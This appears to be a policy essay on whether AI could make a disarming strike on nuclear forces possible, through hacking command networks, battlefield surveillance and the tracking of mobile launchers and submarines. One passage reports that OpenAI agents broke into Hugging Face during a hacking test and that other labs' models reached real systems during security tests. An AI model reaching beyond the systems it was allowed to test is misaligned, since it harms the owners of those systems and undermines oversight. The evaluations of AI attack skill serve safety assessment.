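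Hackers' unfamiliarity with old or obscure machinery may protect it less than it used to. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test by the American consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory of industrial machinery. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one case they went from a breach at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. But the models had a route to the machinery, which an air gap is meant to prevent.

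### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, where the top rating is "Critical". It had rated earlier models "High". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out "Critical" for Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach that level.

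A model qualifies for the rating if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. AISI says its results support the rating, and Zero Energy is close to the second condition.

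OpenAI's own evidence mostly concerns the first. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a hardened operating system.

Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, found clearer limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges but none of the "Elite" ones, and Irregular did not see it succeed against "fully hardened targets". OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened", but a "Critical" model can still fail against the best-protected systems, which Winter-Levy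 expects to include nuclear command networks.

An operation against nuclear command might have to stay hidden for years, so Irregular's results on evasion are especially relevant to a disarming attack. On short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, Astra's average success rate was 100 percent, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, the two models were almost level, at 52 and 51 percent.

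AI models have also broken into real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most of these models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

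### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Whether AI hacking favours attackers or defenders depends partly on how quickly people fix the flaws that AI finds. On 3 November 2026, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

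Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved were new. Attackers were using AI to carry out familiar kinds of attack faster and more cheaply, mostly against organisations that had neglected basic security. So far, the surge in newly discovered flaws has shown up more in software updates than in known attacks, though a state that had found a valuable flaw would keep it secret.

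Horne's figures count the fixes programmers have written, whether or not owners have installed them. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to install fixes within hours and expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). That is realistic for a company's web server but much harder for the devices built into factories and power networks. Geller (2026) reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that AI has found new vulnerabilities in such devices.

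Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to favour attackers for now because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker whose AI accidentally crashes a computer in a nuclear system may lose access to it, but the same mistake by a defender's AI during repairs could knock out part of the early-warning network the defender is trying to keep running.

Rapid fixing makes it harder to save up attacks for a single day. A state planning a disarming strike would need a stock of secret flaws, and every large update might remove some of them without the state knowing. Danzig describes this kind of perishable advantage, and AI shortens how long it lasts. But rapid fixing helps most with widely used software, which many people search for flaws. Outsiders can't check secret, custom-built command software, so its owner has to find the flaws.

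### What the factoring of RSA-260 means

An attacker could also try to break a command system's encryption. RSA, a widely used method, relies on a large number made by multiplying two primes. Anyone who can factor that number, or find the two primes, can read the messages or forge a digital signature. Researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers.

Eric Lu factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 on 3 September 2026, breaking a factoring record that had stood since February 2020, according to *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026).

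Modern systems generally use keys of at least 2,048 bits, and longer keys are much harder to break. *New RSA number factored* puts the security of an 862-bit key at 74 bits, on a scale where each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. The standard estimates are 80 bits for a 1,024-bit key, which would take about 64 times as much work to break as an 862-bit key, and 112 bits for a 2,048-bit key, which would take more than a hundred billion times as much.

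A state with a great deal of computing power might therefore be able to break into a military link that still relied on 1,024-bit RSA keys, and to read any messages it had recorded from that link in the past. Some such links may exist, since military equipment stays in service for decades and governments keep the details secret. But factoring doesn't help against links whose two ends already share a secret key, or against the printed random codes that Fearon recommends, because neither relies on a product of primes. To prevent a launch, an attacker who can read the order would also have to stop it from reaching the crew.

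### How far the test is from a nuclear command system

Zero Energy resembles the part of a disarming cyberattack in which the attacker uses a foothold inside a protected network to take it over. The table lists the gaps between Zero Energy and a nuclear command system, and gives a judgment on whether more capable AI could close each one.

| | Zero Energy | Nuclear command system | Could more capable AI close the gap? |
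|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Models started with a connection to the network | Air gaps around many parts; some links must use radio | Partly, by deceiving insiders or compromising suppliers |
| Defenders | Automated protection only | Trained staff who can investigate, disconnect systems and switch to backups | Partly, depending on the AI the defenders have |
| Documentation | Mostly commercial software that anyone can study | Secret and often custom-built | Partly, once someone has obtained the designs or code |
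| Variety of equipment | One small company network, largely Windows | More than 150 systems in the United States, of different ages and types | Largely for computers; not for channels without any |
| Need for simultaneous effect | None; one goal, reached at any time | Every usable route for orders must fail together and stay down | Partly, by preparing and timing many attacks |
| Tolerance of failure | High; models could try again | Almost none; one surviving route could allow retaliation | No, though it could make failure less likely |

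The gap in defenders may narrow first. AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges, which would show whether models can learn to avoid detection as well as they now break in. Closing the documentation gap depends more on spying than on hacking skill.

An attacker's skill doesn't change the consequences of a failed attack, and the attacker can't easily judge from that skill how likely failure is. AISI could run GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times on the same network, but even 12 successes leave some doubt, because a model that failed one time in five would still have about a 7 percent chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. A state attacking a nuclear command system couldn't test its attack repeatedly on the real target, and if its first attempt failed, it might not get a second.

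## How transparent battlefields have become

A state that can't disable an enemy's weapons by hacking could try to find and destroy them instead. In the 1990s, American officers were already forecasting a nearly transparent battlefield.

In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, Lin (2025) traces hopes for a transparent battlefield to the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition with precision-guided weapons and advanced surveillance drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait in a ground offensive of about 100 hours and lost few soldiers. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". In 2001 Admiral William Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly predicted that American forces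 would see "everything of military significance in the combat zone".

American forces then spent much of the next two decades in Iraq and Afghanistan, fighting insurgents whom they could see on camera but could not tell from civilians. Lin quotes Geist's conclusion that new military computers and networks repeatedly "fail to live up to expectations about their military effect". The ambition survives in what Lin calls a "God's-eye view", in which AI combines satellite and drone images, intercepted signals and intelligence reports into a picture that is only moments old.

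Fogleman's deadline has passed. His forecast has roughly come true along a strip of Ukraine, where a soldier who moves in the open is likely to attract a drone, but not across the earth's surface as a whole.

### From sensor to strike

Seeing a target is only the first step in destroying it. The US Air Force lists the steps as "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". A sensor has to detect something, and a person or program has to identify it and locate it precisely. The attacker then follows it, decides to strike, hits it, and checks the result.

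The chain succeeds only if all six steps do. If each step worked 95 percent of the time, independently of the rest, the chain would succeed only about 74 percent of the time. Making one step perfect would raise that to about 77 percent. Speed matters too, because a moving target may be gone by the time the weapon arrives.

The best-known AI system for this work is the American military's Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Maven takes in data from more than 150 kinds of sensor. It detects and classifies people, vehicles and equipment, marks their locations, and can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Another tool then recommends a weapon for each target. Maven therefore speeds up most of the steps between collecting sensor data and deciding to strike.

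The 2026 war with Iran was Maven's largest test so far. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, reports that Maven helped American forces strike ten times as many targets in the first 24 hours as they could have before it existed. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that in the first days of bombing, the United States and Israel hit significantly more targets a day than either country had in any other campaign in recent decades.

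Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, described its opening as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). If American forces managed half as much in 2003, long before Maven, the tenfold figure can't describe the software's effect on how many targets they could strike in a day. The software may have multiplied the number that a given staff could prepare.

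The pace of strikes also fell. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after three weeks American forces were striking 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* suggests that planners had used up their original list and needed time to identify and validate new targets, while aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Maven could nominate 13,000 targets in 13 hours at its top rate, so a shortage of nominations probably did not hold the campaign back.

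Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* puts usage at 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that AI models process). That shows how heavily the staff relied on the system, but little about how accurate it was. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment to Al-Monitor on its performance.

Faster targeting doesn't guarantee correct identification. On the first day of the war, a bomb or missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. The *New York Times*, which the Arms Control Association cites, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible. Al-Monitor says the building was once part of a military complex. If the attackers relied on old information, they could have known exactly where the building was and still been wrong about what it was. Whether or not software proposed the school as a target,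 faster targeting leaves people less time to notice such a mistake.

Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, gives units a shared picture of the front and helps check the results of strikes. Units record each hit on video in Delta, and Brave1, a government-backed defence technology organisation, verifies it (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). Units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for more drones and other equipment.

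Organisation may matter as much as software. In The Insider's *Ukraine’s “middle strike”*, the military analyst Kirill Mikhailov credits Ukraine's successes in early 2026 mainly to organisation. Ukraine had introduced one of the important drones half a year earlier but had only recently begun using it on a large scale. Analysts at the Conflict Intelligence Team, an investigative group, told The Insider that Ukraine had long been good at finding targets well behind the front, but had lacked enough weapons to reach them and units whose main job was to strike them.

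### The kill zone in Ukraine

The kill zone is the area in which drones make movement deadly. It runs along a front of more than 700 miles (about 1,100 kilometres) and has grown deeper. The Strategist's *Beyond the front line* (2026) gives its original depth as 5 to 10 kilometres. Ukraine's "Drone Line" project, which began to expand around the start of 2025, was meant to extend it from 10 to 15 kilometres beyond the foremost Russian troops, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026). By September 2026, a Ukrainian military spokesman put the depth at 20 kilometres, Rushton reports.

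Some estimates are much larger. In March 2026, a Russian military channel quoted by the political analysis website Re: Russia described a kill zone reaching 50 to 60 kilometres into the Russian rear. But two months later, George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told The Strategist that Ukraine should try to extend the zone to at least 45 to 50 kilometres. The Russian figure probably describes how far drones could strike, not how far they could watch everything.

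Surveillance seems to thin out quickly with distance. Ukraine now has semi-autonomous attack drones that have a range of 30 to 200 kilometres and cost only thousands of dollars each. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that analysts counted 130 strikes by such drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, or about four a day along the whole front. Analysts miss some strikes, and even a few strikes can make drivers afraid to use a road, but most trucks presumably got through. Mobile nuclear launchers can hide in a country's interior, which is even farther from most of these drones.

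Drones make movement close to the front extremely slow. In NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026), a Ukrainian officer said one group would take four hours to walk a kilometre because the soldiers had to hide whenever they heard a drone. Russian soldiers in some sectors reportedly needed up to three days to cover 15 to 17 kilometres.

Drones also cause most of the losses. Ukraine's defence ministry says they killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026. In September they accounted for 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties, or about 70 percent. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, gives a higher figure of 95 percent in Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, but that is the drones' share of strikes, many of which hit equipment or kill nobody. All these figures come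 from the Ukrainian side. The points system also gives units a reason to overcount, although the video checks limit how much they can.

The time between detection and strike is harder to establish. Russian military bloggers estimate that soldiers who reach certain parts of the front survive for an average of 20 to 35 minutes, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones*. If they are right, detection and strike together usually take less time than that in those areas. But the estimate is informal, and survival time includes time spent unseen. Al-Monitor quotes a speaker at a Palantir event who said that cutting the time between detection and strike "from hours to seconds" makes an adversary obsolete. Such speed may be possible for some targets, but the speaker was making a sales argument, not reporting a measurement.

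### How soldiers adapted

Both armies responded by exposing fewer troops and vehicles to drones. Rob Lee, a former US Marine who studies the war from Ukraine, told NPR that in many places Ukraine has fewer than 10 soldiers per mile of front. They sit underground in groups of two to four and mainly act as spotters for drone operators farther back. Troops travel on foot or by bicycle because drones easily find tanks and armoured carriers. Both sides also hang nets over roads to catch drones. Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults and, according to a Ukrainian researcher quoted in The Strategist, has disguised military trucks as civilian vehicles.

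Drones with thermal cameras can pick out a warm body against cold ground, so darkness no longer offers soldiers much protection, but bad weather still does. In November 2025, Russian soldiers used thick fog to enter the city of Pokrovsk on motorcycles and in battered cars. According to The Insider, it is physically impossible to build a wall of drones that stops all infantry in all weather, day and night.

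Both sides also jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Scharre explained in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most drones in Ukraine were then remotely piloted and useless without the link. To get around jamming, some drones now use unusual frequencies or satellite links, some trail an optical fibre back to the pilot, and others use AI to steer themselves over the last stretch. A Russian soldier quoted by The Insider wrote that a defence against new frequencies can take up to a year to develop.

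Removing the pilot can lead a drone to hit the wrong targets. Mikhailov told The Insider that Russia came to rely more on machine vision after losing illegal access to the Starlink satellite network, and that its software could not tell military targets from civilian ones. The Conflict Intelligence Team also found that Russian strikes behind the front regularly hit farm buildings that actually contained livestock or grain. It blamed poor reconnaissance and a reporting system in which officers reported such strikes to their superiors as successes. An army that makes such errors can hit many places without doing its enemy much military harm.

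### Surprise under heavy surveillance

On 6 August 2024, Ukrainian troops crossed the border into Russia's Kursk region. Within weeks, Ukraine said it held more than 1,000 square kilometres. Thousands of soldiers can't gather near a border without leaving traces, and Russia noticed some. Press reports at the time said that Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, had dismissed warnings of a build-up. *The Guardian* later described documents that Ukraine said its troops had captured, which showed that Russian units in the region had expected an incursion for months.

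Russia saw the signs but misjudged them. Troops on the Ukrainian side of the border could have been there to defend the Sumy region, and an attack looked unlikely while Ukraine was short of soldiers elsewhere. Ukraine also told few people about the plan. More images of the same troops would not have revealed what they were about to do. A capable AI analyst might have given the warnings more weight, but Russian commanders would still have had to believe it and send reinforcements.

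On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several air bases deep inside Russia with small drones it had smuggled in by truck. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20. The trucks were visible on the road but looked like ordinary freight from outside. Unlike in Kursk, there is little public evidence that anyone in Russia had recognised the threat. To stop the attack with surveillance alone, Russia would have needed to search a huge amount of commercial traffic or penetrate the group that planned it.

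The same attack also shows how transparency can help an attacker. Russia's bombers stood in the open at known bases, so Ukraine could easily find them. The difficult part was getting a weapon within range.

Both surprises started outside the zone that drones watched most closely, one across a thinly defended border and the other at sites that were in some cases thousands of kilometres from the front. Surprise on that scale is much harder inside the kill zone. In March 2026, for example, Ukrainian forces spotted a Russian armoured column leaving the town of Huliaipole and struck it, according to The Insider.

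### Hiders and finders

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), examines the contest between hiding and finding, along with those between quantity and quality, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence.

AI is usually forecast to help the side searching for targets, because it can process images, signals and radar returns faster than any human analyst. RAND's researchers expect it to help the hiding side as well, and think the fog of war might even thicken. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their reasoning. An AI could move an army during gaps in satellite coverage, when even a highly intelligent enemy AI would have no satellite data to analyse. It could also produce false radio traffic and direct decoys. Hiding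 the army would only require leaving the enemy with too many possible targets to sort through in time.

Evidence from Ukraine supports part of this argument. Soldiers there survive by hiding, but so far they have done it mostly with tunnels, nets, small groups and fog, which don't require AI. The claim that software could hide a whole army is still a forecast. Hiding also makes an army less effective. Four soldiers in a cellar may be safe from drones, but they can't hold back an assault by themselves, and an army that takes days to reach its own front line has lost much of its usefulness even if it hasn't been destroyed.

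RAND's report on quantity helps explain why surveillance became so dense in Ukraine. It uses Lanchester's square law, a First World War model of attrition in which a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If 300 advanced aircraft, each nine times as effective as a cheap drone, fight 950 of the drones, the aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000. The drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500, and win.

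Lanchester's square law assumes that every unit can find an enemy and aim at it. In his companion model, for units that fire blindly into an area, doubling a force only doubles its strength. A transparent battlefield is closer to the square law's assumption, so numbers matter more. Both sides in Ukraine have responded by mass-producing drones. President Zelensky says Ukraine will make 10 million in 2026, and NPR reports that Russia will probably make more than 7 million.

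An army has to gather its troops in the right place to benefit from having more of them, however, and soldiers who gather under constant surveillance are likely to come under fire before they can attack. Drones have less of this problem because their operators can launch them from scattered positions and have them converge on one spot.

### Whether transparency favours the defender

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon guesses that if more than one state had AGI, better surveillance and targeting would favour the defence in conventional war. Attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground, and he sees no reason why better targeting would help their covering fire more than it helps the defenders shoot at them.

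The war in Ukraine mostly fits his guess. Both sides have dense surveillance, and the front has barely moved in four years. Re: Russia attributes the stalemate to drones, which make it virtually impossible for either army to concentrate a significant force unseen. Russia's casualties for each square kilometre it captured also rose, from 120 in 2024 to 316 in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from Ukraine's presidential office relayed by *Sheet VII · 25 km band*, a web page about the kill zone. Mines, trenches and artillery also slow attackers down, so drones are only part of the cause.

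But defenders also have to cross ground to bring in food and ammunition, evacuate the wounded and replace exhausted soldiers. Mikhailov told The Insider that Russia cut off Ukrainian supply routes in this way both in Kursk, where it eventually retook almost everything it had lost, and during its capture of Pokrovsk. Thin defences also leave gaps. Small groups of Russian infantry have slipped between Ukrainian positions and attacked drone crews and supply lines, forcing Ukrainian units to withdraw even when Russia was losing far more soldiers.

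Attackers are also learning to prepare assaults with drones instead of massed artillery and aircraft. A Telegram channel quoted by The Insider describes a Ukrainian counterattack in early 2026 that began with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow sector, to a depth of about 20 kilometres. Small mobile groups followed, then more drone operators, and the cycle started again. The operation pushed Russian troops back and gave Ukraine time to build defences, but it did not threaten Russia's main supply routes in the area. Elsewhere on the front, Ukrainian units gradually regained lost positions after they switched their targets from infantry to drone operators, artillery and supplies.

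These attacks have gained little ground, so Fearon's guess still looks right when both armies can see the battlefield. But in his own example of Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan had a large advantage in drones, and the defenders couldn't hide and lost territory. Fearon therefore accepts that timing matters. A defender that gets the same technology soon enough can adjust, but an attacker that has it first may be able to take ground before then.

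## Finding hidden nuclear missiles and submarines

A disarming strike would require watching a far larger area than the strip that drones cover in Ukraine, because the weapons may be thousands of kilometres inside a country or far out at sea.

Silos are the easiest to find because building one takes months of digging that satellites can photograph. In 2021, American researchers discovered three large Chinese silo fields in commercial satellite images. An attacker who knows where a silo is can use that knowledge for decades. A government can still save its silo-based missiles by launching them before the enemy's warheads land, but it has to decide very quickly. In one case in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024), an American president would have about 14 minutes after radar confirmed a Russian missile attack on silos in North Dakota.

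Bombers usually sit at known airfields, and Russia normally stores the bombers' nuclear weapons separately. That leaves mobile launchers and ballistic missile submarines as the weapons most likely to survive a surprise attack.

### What each country can hide

The Russian figures below come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The Chinese silo and patrol figures come from Kristensen and Korda's chapter *World nuclear forces* (2026) in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The other figures are common public estimates.

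| | Silos for intercontinental missiles | Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | Ballistic missile submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 400 loaded | None | 14, with 8 to 10 usually at sea |
| Russia | About 126, some possibly empty | 198 | 13, with about 2 in overhaul |
| China | More than 100 loaded in three new fields, plus older ones | Somewhat more than 100 | 6, with one on patrol almost continuously |

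Russia and China usually park their mobile missile launchers in garrisons at known locations and send them out in a crisis. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, therefore thinks a surprise attack in peacetime is most likely to succeed. The attacker could hit the launchers in their garrisons and would have to search only for the few submarines at sea.

Pimpale acknowledges that several branches of the armed forces would need months to prepare such an attack, and a leak could prompt the defender to move its launchers onto the roads. Better surveillance could make the start of that dispersal more dangerous. Fetter and Sankaran point out that an attacker who saw launchers getting ready to leave might feel pressure to strike before they dispersed.

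Missing even one submarine could be disastrous. The Bulletin's estimates work out at 64 warheads for each Russian submarine that is not in overhaul.

### How far a lost target can go

Suppose a satellite sees a launcher and then loses it. If the launcher travels at speed *v* for time *t*, it can be anywhere within a distance *vt* of its last known position. The area to search is a circle:

*A* = π(*vt*)²

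A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour and stays out of sight for 30 minutes could be anywhere in an area of about 1,257 square kilometres. After only 5 minutes, the area is about 35 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so halving the gap between sightings cuts it to a quarter.

Sharper images help an analyst tell a launcher from a lorry, but they don't shrink the circle that has to be searched. Even a perfect photograph taken half an hour ago leaves 1,257 square kilometres to search. Sharper images also require more satellites for the same coverage. Fetter and Sankaran, drawing on a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office, estimate that 88 large radar satellites could watch a given area 75 percent of the time in enough detail to show objects a metre across. Showing objects a tenth of that size for the same share of the time would take 300.

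The launcher also keeps moving while the attacker decides what to do and while the missile is in the air. Even if the attacker knew the launcher's exact position when firing, the launcher could be anywhere within an area of about 870 square kilometres by the time a missile arrived 25 minutes later. If the position was already 30 minutes old at firing, the area would be more than 4,200 square kilometres. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 10 minutes, which would cut the area to about 140 square kilometres if the attacker knew the exact position when firing.

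Real launchers are long and very heavy, so rivers, weak bridges, steep slopes and soft ground keep them out of parts of the circle. On a single road with no turnings, a launcher unseen for half an hour would be somewhere along 40 kilometres of road, 20 in each direction. That length grows in proportion to time, while the circle's area grows with the square of time. Every junction adds road to search, so launchers are safest where there are many roads or where they can drive off-road.

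A missile submarine on patrol is much slower than a truck but can stay out of sight for far longer. At 5 knots (about 9 kilometres an hour), a submarine undetected for a day could be anywhere in about 155,000 square kilometres, an area larger than England. Coastlines, narrow straits and shallow water shrink that area if the submarine stays close to home, but have little effect on it in the open Pacific.

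### Watching the roads from space

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) makes the best-known case that nuclear weapons are getting harder to hide. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. States have traditionally protected their arsenals by hardening or concealing them, and Lieber and Press argue that more accurate missiles undermine hardening while better sensors undermine concealment. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

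Their argument about accuracy is the simpler of the two, because a silo can't move. According to Pimpale's summary of their figures, several countries have short- and medium-range missiles that land within 50 metres of the target half the time. At that accuracy, a warhead of about 5 kilotons, a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, could destroy a hardened silo.

Concealment is harder to overcome, and the difficulty depends on the country. Lieber and Press used North Korea, which is small and has few good roads, as their example for finding mobile launchers. China is about 80 times as large and Russia about 140 times. Much of that land has no roads a launcher could use, but both countries still have far more hiding places than North Korea.

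Ordinary camera satellites can't keep watch over such areas because they need daylight and fairly clear skies, which coincide over land only about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once for less than 1 percent of the year.

Radar works at night and through cloud. One kind makes detailed images of the ground, and another detects moving objects by how their motion shifts the echo's frequency. The second kind can't detect a launcher once it parks, so the system has to switch to imaging and work out which parked vehicle it had been following. When the launcher sets off again, the system has to work out which moving vehicle it is, perhaps among many other trucks.

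Pimpale writes that radar satellites currently pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes, so an attacker could have to search up to 1,257 square kilometres for each moving launcher. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a system for tracking moving vehicles in 2028. Pimpale argues that a country could build a constellation for continuous tracking today without advanced AI.

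Cost estimates vary widely. The most capable system in the Congressional Budget Office's study had 21 satellites and would have cost 33 to 46 billion dollars to design and build. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, simulated satellite constellations and attacks on mobile launchers, and found that tracking would require 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

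Small satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram radar satellites for 5 to 10 million dollars each. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that one of them can survey about a hundredth as much area as a satellite in the Congressional Budget Office's study. About 2,100 small satellites would therefore cover as much area as the study's 21 large ones, and they would cost roughly 10 to 20 billion dollars before launch. They might not track moving trucks as well, but cost no longer looks like a reliable obstacle for a superpower.

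### How launchers can stay hidden

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a launcher crew can park under a roof whenever one passes and drive between passes. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that much of the research on tracking assumes crews will operate their launchers badly. He concludes that simple operational changes are enough to keep the launchers safe today, and that countermeasures that already partly exist could protect them into the near future.

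Once satellites are always overhead, the owner can no longer time launcher movements to avoid them. The owner could then cover stretches of remote road with metal mesh to block radar and fabric to block cameras. Pimpale expects this would take only weeks or months. The attacker might respond with satellites that use lasers to detect exhaust gas leaking from the covered roads, although nobody has shown that such a satellite could pick out a single truck. The owner could then seal and ventilate the covered roads or run the launchers on electric power.

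*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a 2020 report by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, compares mobile missiles and the hunt for them to two species that evolve in response to each other. Pimpale thinks the attacker would gain from this competition even if it never found every launcher, because the owner would end up replacing cheap trucks on public roads with an expensive network of tunnels. But an attacker that knows a launcher is somewhere in a long tunnel may still have to destroy the whole tunnel.

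An attacker that knows roughly where a launcher is could also bombard the whole area. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take between several and a dozen nuclear warheads if the launcher were confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it could take any of several roads or drive off-road. At 24 warheads per launcher, attacking Russia's 198 mobile launchers would take 4,752 warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate that all nuclear powers combined had fewer than that deployed in January 2026, at 4,012.

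The alternative is to send each missile its target's updated position as it flies. The United States has not built its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, partly because an enemy might interfere with the signal and even divert the warhead. American warheads also can't change course once the missile has released them, about 10 minutes after launch. An attacker would therefore need many new missiles, as well as new satellites, to use continuous tracking.

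### The hunts in Iraq and Iran

The best-known attempt to find mobile missiles in wartime failed. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 88 Scud missiles, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The coalition controlled the air, and its aircraft flew roughly 1,500 sorties against the launchers and their possible hiding places. On 42 occasions, controllers sent nearby aircraft to an area where a launcher was operating, but the crews saw the target well enough to release a weapon only eight times. The US Air Force's postwar survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

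The hunt did reduce Iraq's rate of fire, from nearly five missiles a day in the first ten days to about one and a half a day after that, perhaps because crews spent more time hiding. That was useful against conventional missiles, but delaying a nuclear power's retaliation by a few hours would not prevent it.

Sensors have improved a great deal since then. In 1991 the American radar aircraft that tracked moving vehicles had only just entered service, and armed drones did not yet patrol for hours over suspected hiding places. But the launchers in western Iraq operated in open desert, which is easier to search than most of Russia's terrain. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, writes that potential adversaries learned from the war that mobile launchers were hard to find and therefore more likely to survive than fixed ones.

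Attacks on Iran's launchers in the 12-day war of June 2025 went much better. Israel said it had put at least half of them out of action, and some Israeli estimates were closer to two-thirds. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles, in salvos that became much smaller as the war went on. Israeli aircraft and drones could stay over western Iran and attack a launcher soon after finding it, which left it little time to get away. Years of intelligence gathering also helped, because Israel already knew where many of the bases and tunnel entrances were.

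Even so, some of Iran's launchers survived the first five weeks of the larger American and Israeli campaign in 2026, despite its AI-assisted targeting.

Russia and China would be harder targets because their air defences would shoot down most drones. An attacker could not count on patrolling over their launchers as Israel did over Iran's. If it relied on long-range missiles instead, the launchers would have 20 to 40 minutes to move.

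The Iraqi and Iranian crews also gave away their positions whenever they fired, because the enemy could trace the flash back to the launcher. A country fighting a conventional war has to launch missiles repeatedly, but a nuclear launcher may need to fire only once, and destroying it afterward would not stop its missile. Some of the success against Iran came from attacking launchers that had already fired, which would not help in a disarming strike.

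### Listening for submarines

Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves do, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. In deep water, differences in temperature and pressure can trap sound in a layer that carries it for hundreds of miles. During the Cold War, the United States placed underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet submarines had to pass to get within missile range of America. The microphones gave a rough position, which aircraft and attack submarines then narrowed down.

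In the 1980s, longer-range missiles allowed Soviet submarines to stay in "bastions", defended waters near their own coast. The United States towed microphones behind ships to track them there, tapped undersea cables and sent attack submarines to trail them. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s as saying that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". If that was true, a superpower could find most of its rival's submarines 40 years ago, without AI.

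Submarines have become quieter since then. In 2018, a retired senior US Navy intelligence officer said that even China's missile submarines, which most analysts consider noisier than Russia's, were too quiet for the navy to be sure of finding them in a crisis. More sensitive microphones don't solve the problem, because they also pick up more noise from waves, rain, whales and ships.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. Low-frequency versions reach about 50 to 100 kilometres, but they also reveal where the searching ship is. Rocks, fish and the seabed return echoes too, and AI can help distinguish these from a submarine's. Pimpale is optimistic overall about finding submarines, but doubts that better sound processing alone would end the submarines' advantage.

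### Magnetism, wakes, heat and light

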